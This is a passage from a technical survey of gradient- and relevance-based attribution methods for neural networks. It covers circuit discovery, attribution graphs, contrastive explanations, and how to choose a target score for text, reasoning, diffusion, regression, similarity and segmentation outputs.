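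They tested the finished circuit by setting everything outside it in the real model to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches a model with every node averaged. When the task was choosing between singular and plural verbs, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later found circuits of similar quality with RelP, which needs only one backward pass.

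One circuit deals with sentences such as *The athlete that the managers like does*. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the start of a phrase or clause that modifies the subject, and the circuit uses them to carry the subject's number to the end of the relative clause. A third group promotes singular or plural verbs. This comes close to scoring a syntactic relationship, which Lyu and colleagues thought gradients couldn't do. But the researchers kept the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label every one, and it explained only 21% of the model's performance.

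The circuit includes the errors as nodes, but nobody knows what they represent. This is a serious gap, because the errors account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

### Circuits without a dictionary

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, question whether the dictionary is necessary. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. An MLP layer first computes a long list of hidden activations, then mixes them into a shorter output vector. Earlier work treated the entries of the output vector as neurons. The hidden activations are a more natural choice, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, while the axes of the output vector have no special role.

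On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. Autoencoder features still did slightly better than hidden activations when Integrated Gradients chose the nodes, but not when RelP did, which here also held the attention weights fixed. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, and removing them destroyed almost all of its ability to make that choice.

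Arora and colleagues then studied a two-step question, in which the model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

Using neurons as the features avoids reconstruction error and the need to train an autoencoder. These results also weaken the argument that a dictionary is needed because neuron circuits are too large. But a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may still be hard to understand and need a long description.

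### Attribution graphs

The alternative is to build a more readable copy of the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP layers using sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

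For each prompt, they hold the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation fixed at their actual values, and add error terms so that the copy's activations match those of the original model exactly. A backward pass starts from one feature and runs to the earlier features, embeddings and error terms. It doesn't pass through the original MLPs, since the transcoder features take their place. The strength of a connection is

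activation of the source feature × weight of all linear paths to the target

With everything else fixed, these paths are linear, so the connections into a feature add up exactly to its value before the activation function, with no Taylor approximation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* uses the same property to study GPT-2 Small.

In one example, the model completes *The National Digital Analytics Group (N* with *DAG*. In the graph, features for *Digital*, *Analytics* and *Group* activate other features that promote each word's first letter, and these promote *DAG*. *National* has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because the attention weights are fixed.

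The calculation is exact for the copy, which differs from the original model. Without the error terms and frozen quantities, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. Those cases excluded tokens that the model could easily predict, so the figure for ordinary text could be higher. The error terms correct the copy's values, but they have no incoming connections, so any path traced back to one ends there. The researchers also have to prune the graph to make it readable, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

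The researchers checked the graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The effects were generally of the kind predicted, with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for making the graphs on open models and describes the graphs as only partly revealing the model's steps. Neuronpedia, which hosts an interactive version, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

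### Do the names fit the features?

A backward pass can score an internal feature, but a person or another program still has to say what the feature means. Achtibat and colleagues say they based their names for channels, such as "black eyes", on a subjective reading of example pictures. Such names can be too narrow. In one of their cases, an image network used a filter to detect faint watermarks in photographs of safes, mops and several other objects. The obvious label, "writing", would leave out the filter's role in recognising a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. A developer who deleted the filter to remove the reliance on watermarks might therefore have damaged legitimate uses.

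Marks and colleagues found that crowdworkers rated sparse features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. But a feature that is easy to interpret can still have the wrong label. A stronger test is to intervene on features based on their labels and check whether the model's behavior changes as expected.

Marks and colleagues removed features from a classifier that tells professors from nurses. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person looked through the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task, without using any examples that broke the link between gender and profession. On balanced test data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5% overall, and from 24.4% to 76.0% for the worst-affected combination of gender and profession. The share of the classifier's answers that matched gender fell from 87.4%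 to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The labels were accurate enough for this repair. An attribution map over the words could not have supported it, because deleting *she* from one text doesn't change what the classifier has learned. But gender is easy to recognise in a list of examples. Someone looking for a fault they had never thought of would have to notice it among the labels, and the labels wouldn't help if the fault lay in the reconstruction error.

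## What if the output is not a class label?

A backward pass starts from one number, such as the logit of a class. But a generated paragraph is a series of tokens, a segmentation mask has a label for every pixel, and a generated image consists of hundreds of thousands of colour values. To compute an attribution map for such an output, users first have to reduce it to one number, and there are usually several reasonable ways to do that. Lyu and colleagues list this poor fit as a weakness of backpropagation-based methods in general.

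### A number for a paragraph

A language model writes one token at a time, and each step is a classification over its vocabulary. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the log probability of the answer is a sum over the steps:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, earlier answer tokens)

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the sum of their natural log-probabilities is about −1.02. This sum has a gradient, so it can serve as the target score. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability and leaves the ranking of the prompt tokens unchanged.

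*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) uses this average as one of several "scalarizers", functions that turn a text output into a number. Other scalarizers need only the text, and compare the original answer with the answer the model writes after part of its input is removed. In one example, the input includes the phrase "born and raised in Houston", about a singer. Without *and raised*, the model answers that she was born in Houston, which has a similarity of 0.4 to the original answer. Without the whole phrase, it answers that the information isn't in the context, and the similarity drops to 0.01.

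Text similarity works for removal methods, but backpropagation can't use it. A tiny change in an embedding usually doesn't change which words the model chooses, so the derivative of the similarity is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation therefore needs the model's probabilities for the original answer, which stays fixed. It estimates how much less likely that answer would become, but it doesn't show what the model would write instead.

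### Five choices

Nguyen argues that an attribution score for a generative language model has no fixed meaning until the user has settled five things:

- **Score:** the quantity to explain, such as a logit or a log probability.
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed during the calculation.
- **Output:** one token, a longer span or an intermediate state.
- **Process:** how the model generates text, for example from left to right.
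- **Eligible features:** which parts of the input may receive credit.

Suppose a model translates *The dog is black* as *Le chien est noir*, and we want to explain why it produced *noir*. If every earlier token can receive credit, most of it goes to *Le chien est*, because those words help predict what comes next. If we hold the French words fixed and let only the prompt receive credit, the credit concentrates on *black*. If the output is the whole French sentence, the scores describe how the English words influenced all of the French ones. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients in all three cases.

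The first map can lead to a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. If a developer finds an invented fact in a summary, the map for the invented token may highlight the summary's own preceding words and almost nothing in the source document. A passage in the document could still have led the model to the invented fact, because the map only covers the prediction of the next token. The developer would therefore be wrong to conclude from the map that the document played no part.

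To measure how much attribution a model's own words receive, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE's answers to 120 short factual questions, with up to 16 tokens per answer. The earlier answer tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting markers the remaining 36%. Holding the answer tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, and their top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average.

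The choice of score had a similar effect. These are the rank correlations between prompt-token rankings for the same generated token:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Logit and log probability | 0.57 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 |
| Log probability and probability | 0.47 |

Some of this reordering is specific to Integrated Gradients. The gradient of a probability is the gradient of the log probability multiplied by the probability. At any one input, this multiplies every token's attribution by the same positive number, so plain gradients would give identical rankings for the two scores. Integrated Gradients averages over a path along which the probability changes, so the two scores weight parts of the path differently.

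The same is true of holding the answer tokens fixed. Let f = ab + 0.8c, where a and c come from the prompt, b comes from the answer, and all three equal 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to a and 0.8 to c. If b stays at 1 along the whole path, a gets 1 and ranks above c. Gradient times input assigns 1 to a and 0.8 to c whether or not b is held fixed, so excluding b only removes its score from the map. Integration error may also have lowered the correlations, since OLMoE is the mixture-of-experts model on which completeness failed badly.

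Still, the choice between a logit and a log probability affects every gradient method, and so does the choice of which tokens the map covers. A test of the map should use the same score and the same tokens. If a map covers only the prompt, Nguyen would delete only prompt tokens, leave the answer in place and measure the change in the score that the map explains.

### Why this token and not that one?

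An attribution map of one logit can be uninformative even when the output is a single token. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked why GPT-2 continues *Can you stop the dog from* with *barking*. Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here *from*. That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in *-ing*, but it would support *crying* or *walking* just as well.

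A contrastive explanation asks why the model predicted one token, the target, instead of another, the foil. The target score is the difference between their logits, so for a token with embedding xᵢ, gradient times input becomes

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∇(logit of target − logit of foil)

where the gradient is with respect to xᵢ. Because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, this equals the target's ordinary score minus the foil's. The following figures are invented.

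| Word | *barking* | *crying* | *barking* minus *crying* |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| from | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Evidence for any *-ing* verb cancels out, and *dog* ranks highest. In the real GPT-2 example, *dog* was evidence for *barking* over *crying*, while *stop* was evidence for *barking* over *walking*. Neither map fully explains *barking*, because each covers only the comparison with one foil.

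Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as *Katherine can't help herself* and *Katherine can't help himself*. A rule identified the earlier word that determines which version is grammatical, here *Katherine*. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive maps generally ranked that word higher than ordinary maps did. Ordinary maps didn't always beat random scores. The advantage of contrastive maps was usually larger when that word was further from the prediction.

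The rule comes from English grammar rather than from the model, so a high rank partly measures plausibility. A model could assign *herself* a higher probability because it is more common in such sentences. But a model that reliably gets both members of such pairs right has to use the decisive word somehow, so this is better evidence than agreement with a reader's intuition. Contrastive maps also helped people predict which of two words GPT-2 would choose.

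### Contrastive maps of real failures

Tan and colleagues tried the approach on mistakes that language models make on standard benchmarks. They looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong and for an alternative to it. They used four language models to identify candidates for the wrong token, and human annotators checked the candidates on which at least two models agreed. The alternative had to lead to a correct answer when substituted, and its logit had to be more than 1 below the wrong token's. They then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two logits.

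Most failures didn't yield such a pair:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | With a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step work with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Overall, the method could be applied to only about one failure in five. On every benchmark except EvalPlus, the main obstacle was the lack of a suitable alternative token. One better token won't fix the output if the model has chosen a bad plan or can't do the task at all. Tan and colleagues could have relaxed the requirement, since in a check on 12 cases, using other alternatives left about three quarters of the ten most important tokens the same.

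Among the usable cases, the input map alone was enough to identify the cause of most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote one anyway. The word *commas* in the prompt counted against writing the comma in the map for the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in the map for Qwen3-0.6B.

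In a closer analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the input map did not help explain 23. Tracing relevance through the hidden layers explained some of these, but left many of the mathematical errors unexplained. For instance, after writing that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4, Qwen3-0.6B chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. A map can show which digits the model used, but not where its calculation of the power went wrong.

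Whether a map "reveals" a cause is also a human judgement. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of MATH and 47% of EvalPlus. Their agreement on EvalPlus later rose to 88%. Mixing in random maps without telling the annotators would have shown how often people find a convincing explanation in noise.

A second test depends less on judgement. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

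| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures where this worked |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The LRP maps therefore highlighted tokens that mattered for the mistake. But the model did not necessarily find the right answer when it stopped predicting the wrong token, and masking can change a prediction just by damaging the text.

Tan and colleagues also report that relevance became more negative, and so more favourable to the correct token, in larger models and later in training. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because relevance scores add up roughly to the logit difference and so have to fall somewhere when a better model stops preferring the wrong token. The maps also show where the scores fell. In the larger models, the relevance of the words that state the instruction shifted from neutral or positive to clearly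 negative.

Most of these failures came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and none of the models studied had more than 8 billion. Stronger models make fewer mistakes that a single token could fix, so they may well have a lower share of usable cases.

### Reasoning text

Suppose a prompt says that Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens, and a model writes *3 × 4 = 12, so the answer is 12*. The model can copy the second *12* from the first. If we explain the second *12* while holding the model's earlier output fixed, the numbers in the prompt may receive almost no credit, even though the answer depends on them.

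*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with a method called CAGE. For each generated token or sentence, CAGE computes an attribution map over all the text before it, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the map to sum to 1. It then passes credit back through the intermediate text.

For example, let a reasoning step draw 0.8 of its credit from prompt sentence A and 0.2 from sentence B. The answer draws 0.1 from A, 0.3 from B and 0.6 from the step. The total credit is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 for A and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 for B. Counting only direct credit would give 0.1 and 0.3 and put B first. For longer texts, the same calculation for every token at once is

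Y = M(I − M)⁻¹ = M + M² + M³ + …

where M contains the rescaled maps, I is the identity matrix, and each power of M adds the paths with one more step.

Across four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, Walker and Ewetz report average gains of up to 40% over existing methods. Their tests used tasks that need several steps, where ignoring the intermediate text does the most harm. They acknowledge that CAGE is an abstraction and doesn't describe the model's internal computation. The simplifications have consequences:

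- If a reasoning step counts against the answer, its negative score becomes zero, and the prompt words behind that step get no blame.
- Every token's credit must sum to 1, even for a comma that the model would have written after almost any prompt.
- Multiplying 0.6 by 0.8 assumes that the answer used the part of the step that came from A. If A determined the step's wording and the answer used only its number, A gets too much credit.

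None of this is necessary if the output to explain is the entire text, including the reasoning. The log probability of the whole text has a separate term for each reasoning step, which captures the prompt's effect on that step. Explaining only the final answer leaves those terms out. Most users then want to explain the probability of the answer averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written, and one backward pass through one text doesn't give the gradient of that average. A more direct check is to remove a sentence from the prompt and have the model write its reasoning and answer again several times.

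Other work changes how the method scores each token. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) combines second derivatives with a gating step and a term based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It reports more faithful and robust scores than strong existing methods. But HETA takes more time and memory, and becomes less efficient on long texts, such as many reasoning texts.

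Long prompts can make attribution unreliable even when the target is clear. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in irrelevant text, asked the model for it and computed attribution maps for the answer token. With Llama 2 7B, all the existing methods tested, including gradient times input, assigned a substantial share of the total score to irrelevant text. That share grew with prompt length and could exceed 90% at 10,000 tokens.

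This result doesn't necessarily mean the maps ranked the wrong tokens first. If 10,000 irrelevant tokens score 0.001 each and 50 relevant ones score 0.02 each, the irrelevant text receives 91% of the total even though every relevant token scores 20 times as high. In the example Zhang and colleagues show, however, much of the misplaced score went to common function words and punctuation, so the error was uneven and a reader couldn't subtract it as a constant background. Their comparison didn't include LRP.

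### Diffusion language models

Some newer language models don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. There is no natural "next token" to explain. For the prompt *The capital of France is*, Nguyen distinguishes three questions:

- What explains the model's prediction in one particular round, given the prompt and the positions it had already filled?
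- Which round did most to commit the model to *Paris*?
- Which words of the prompt explain the finished answer?

An ordinary gradient can address the first, because a single round is one forward pass. The second concerns rounds, which have no embedding to differentiate with respect to. Nguyen suggests perturbing one round, running the rest of the process and measuring the change in the answer's log probability. For the third, the prompt's influence passes through all the rounds, and gradients can't pass through the discrete choices the model makes between them. One solution is to record those choices and hold them fixed, as with the frozen experts described earlier.

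On Steerling-8B, which works this way, the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores came closer to the correct total as the number of integration steps increased. The remaining error was 18% with 256 steps for the base model and 13% with 2,048 steps for the instruction-tuned version. At two passes per step, 2,048 steps took about 4,096 passes per target. The experiment measured only the total, so it doesn't show whether the individual scores identify the words that mattered.

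### Regression and forecasting

A regression model already outputs a single number, such as a price, so the backward pass has an obvious starting point. The difficulty is deciding what to compare the number with. Suppose a model predicts

price = 100,000 + 2,000 × floor area

and values a house of 100 square metres at 300,000 euros. Gradient times input gives the area a score of 200,000, which compares the house with one of zero square metres. A buyer is more likely to ask why it costs 300,000 and not 250,000, the price of a typical house nearby.

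Subtracting 250,000 from the output leaves the score at 200,000, because the derivative of a constant is zero. Integrated Gradients accounts for the reference through its baseline. With a baseline of 75 square metres, which the model values at 250,000 euros, the area gets a score of 50,000 euros. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) instead restructures the trained model so that its explanation is relative to a chosen reference value, without retraining or repeated evaluations. The scores are in the units of the prediction, such as euros, and closely match explanations based on Shapley values.

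With more than one feature, a reference value alone doesn't determine the attributions. A large old house and a small new one might both be worth 250,000, and comparing our house with each would split the same 50,000 difference between size and age in different ways. This is the baseline problem again, but regression users can often say which comparison they care about.

A forecasting model predicts several variables at once, so the user picks one variable at one time step to explain. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* uses the averaged LRP scores mentioned earlier to decide which past values cause which later ones. In the underlying theory, a past value is a direct cause exactly when the average of its squared derivative is above zero. This relies on several assumptions, including that causes act with a delay and that the model's time window is long enough to include them. In most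 settings with simulated data, the transformer recovered the causes at least as well as specialised methods.

It did worse with hidden variables. For example, suppose hot weather raises ice cream sales at once and electricity use an hour later, but the data don't include temperature. A good forecasting model will use ice cream sales to predict electricity use, and a faithful map will correctly show this, even though ice cream sales don't cause electricity use.

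### Similarity between two inputs

Search engines and photo libraries often compare two inputs by turning each into a vector and taking the dot product. That gives one number but two inputs, and the interesting question is which part of one matched which part of the other. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP to score pairs of features, one from each input. If φₖ(x) is entry k of the vector for x, the method computes

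BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(φₖ(x′))

where ⊗ multiplies every score on the left by every score on the right.

For example, let φ₁ = x₁ + x₂ and φ₂ = 2x₂. The inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the vectors (3, 4) and (3, 2), so their similarity is 9 + 8 = 17. For φ₁, basic LRP gives (1, 2) and (2, 1). For φ₂, it gives (0, 4) and (0, 2). Multiplying and adding gives these scores:

| | Second input, x₁ | Second input, x₂ |
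|---|---|---|
| First input, x₁ | 2 | 1 |
| First input, x₂ | 4 | 10 |

They sum to 17, and the largest comes from the match between the two x₂ features. An ordinary map for the first input would contain only the row totals, 3 and 14, so it wouldn't show which features matched.

BiLRP can produce a very large number of scores. Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which used BiLRP to examine image representations, sums the scores over pairs of patches and leaves out scores near zero. BiLRP also needs a backward pass for each vector entry and each input, or 1,536 passes for vectors of 768 entries. For text, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a similar method, integrated Jacobians, which builds the two sets of scores by averaging over inputs between a reference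 and the real text, much as Integrated Gradients does.

### Masks, boxes and generated images

A segmentation network has a logit for every class at every pixel. A simple target score is the sum of one class's logits over a region M:

s = Σ (logit of class c at pixel p), for all pixels p in M

To investigate why a driving system marked part of a pavement as road, we can let M be that part and attribute the summed difference between the road and pavement logits. The region should be small enough to have one explanation. If an input raises the road logit by 2 at one pixel and lowers it by 2 at another, its gradient for the sum is zero, even though it affects both pixels.

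An object detector outputs boxes, each with a class score and four coordinates. The user can compute an attribution for any of these numbers. The coordinates are regression outputs, so the user can ask why a box's left edge is at pixel 120 and not at 100. The detector usually discards overlapping boxes in a final step that has no useful gradient, so the backward pass has to start from a particular box before that step. A missed pedestrian is harder to explain because there may be no box to start from. The user has to find a candidate box that the detector rejected, if one exists, and ask what kept its score low.

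For a generated image, the target could be the average redness of a region, or the "dog" logit of a separate classifier applied to the image. The second choice explains the generator and the classifier together, so a high score for a prompt word might reflect a quirk of the classifier rather than a visible change in the picture. Image diffusion models also start from random noise, which influences the layout. Holding the noise fixed explains how the prompt shaped a particular picture, while averaging over many noise samples describes the prompt's usual effect. Unlike masked language models, many image models pass continuous values from one step to the next, so a gradient can in principle flow through the whole process. With 50 steps, that means backpropagating through 50 runs of the network.

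### Does the objection still hold?

The objection no longer holds as a claim about what is technically possible, because for most outputs we can get the single number these methods need by specifying what we want to explain. This includes the parse tree in Lyu and colleagues' version of the objection. Many parsers score each possible link between words, so we can explain why *with a telescope* attached to *saw* and not to *man* by starting from the difference between the two link scores.

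That demand is useful because it reveals when methods only seem to disagree. According to Nguyen, methods that look like rivals often explain different things. The three variants in *Jacobian Scopes*, for instance, share one algorithm and differ only in whether they explain a chosen logit, the whole predicted distribution or the model's confidence. But Nguyen's framework doesn't determine which question to ask, so a researcher could try four target scores and publish the most convincing map, which would be selecting for plausibility. Fixing the target score before looking at any maps would prevent this.

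The objection still partly holds when the user has a clear question but no differentiable number matches it. If the user asks why the model chose a plan, there is often no single token to contrast. Tan and colleagues found no suitable alternative token for 68% of the failures in GAIA2's multi-step tasks. If the user asks why the model reached an answer, the explanation depends on reasoning that the model might have written differently. In such cases, a map of one token answers a narrower question than the user asked, and rerunning the model on a changed prompt comes closer to answering the user's question.
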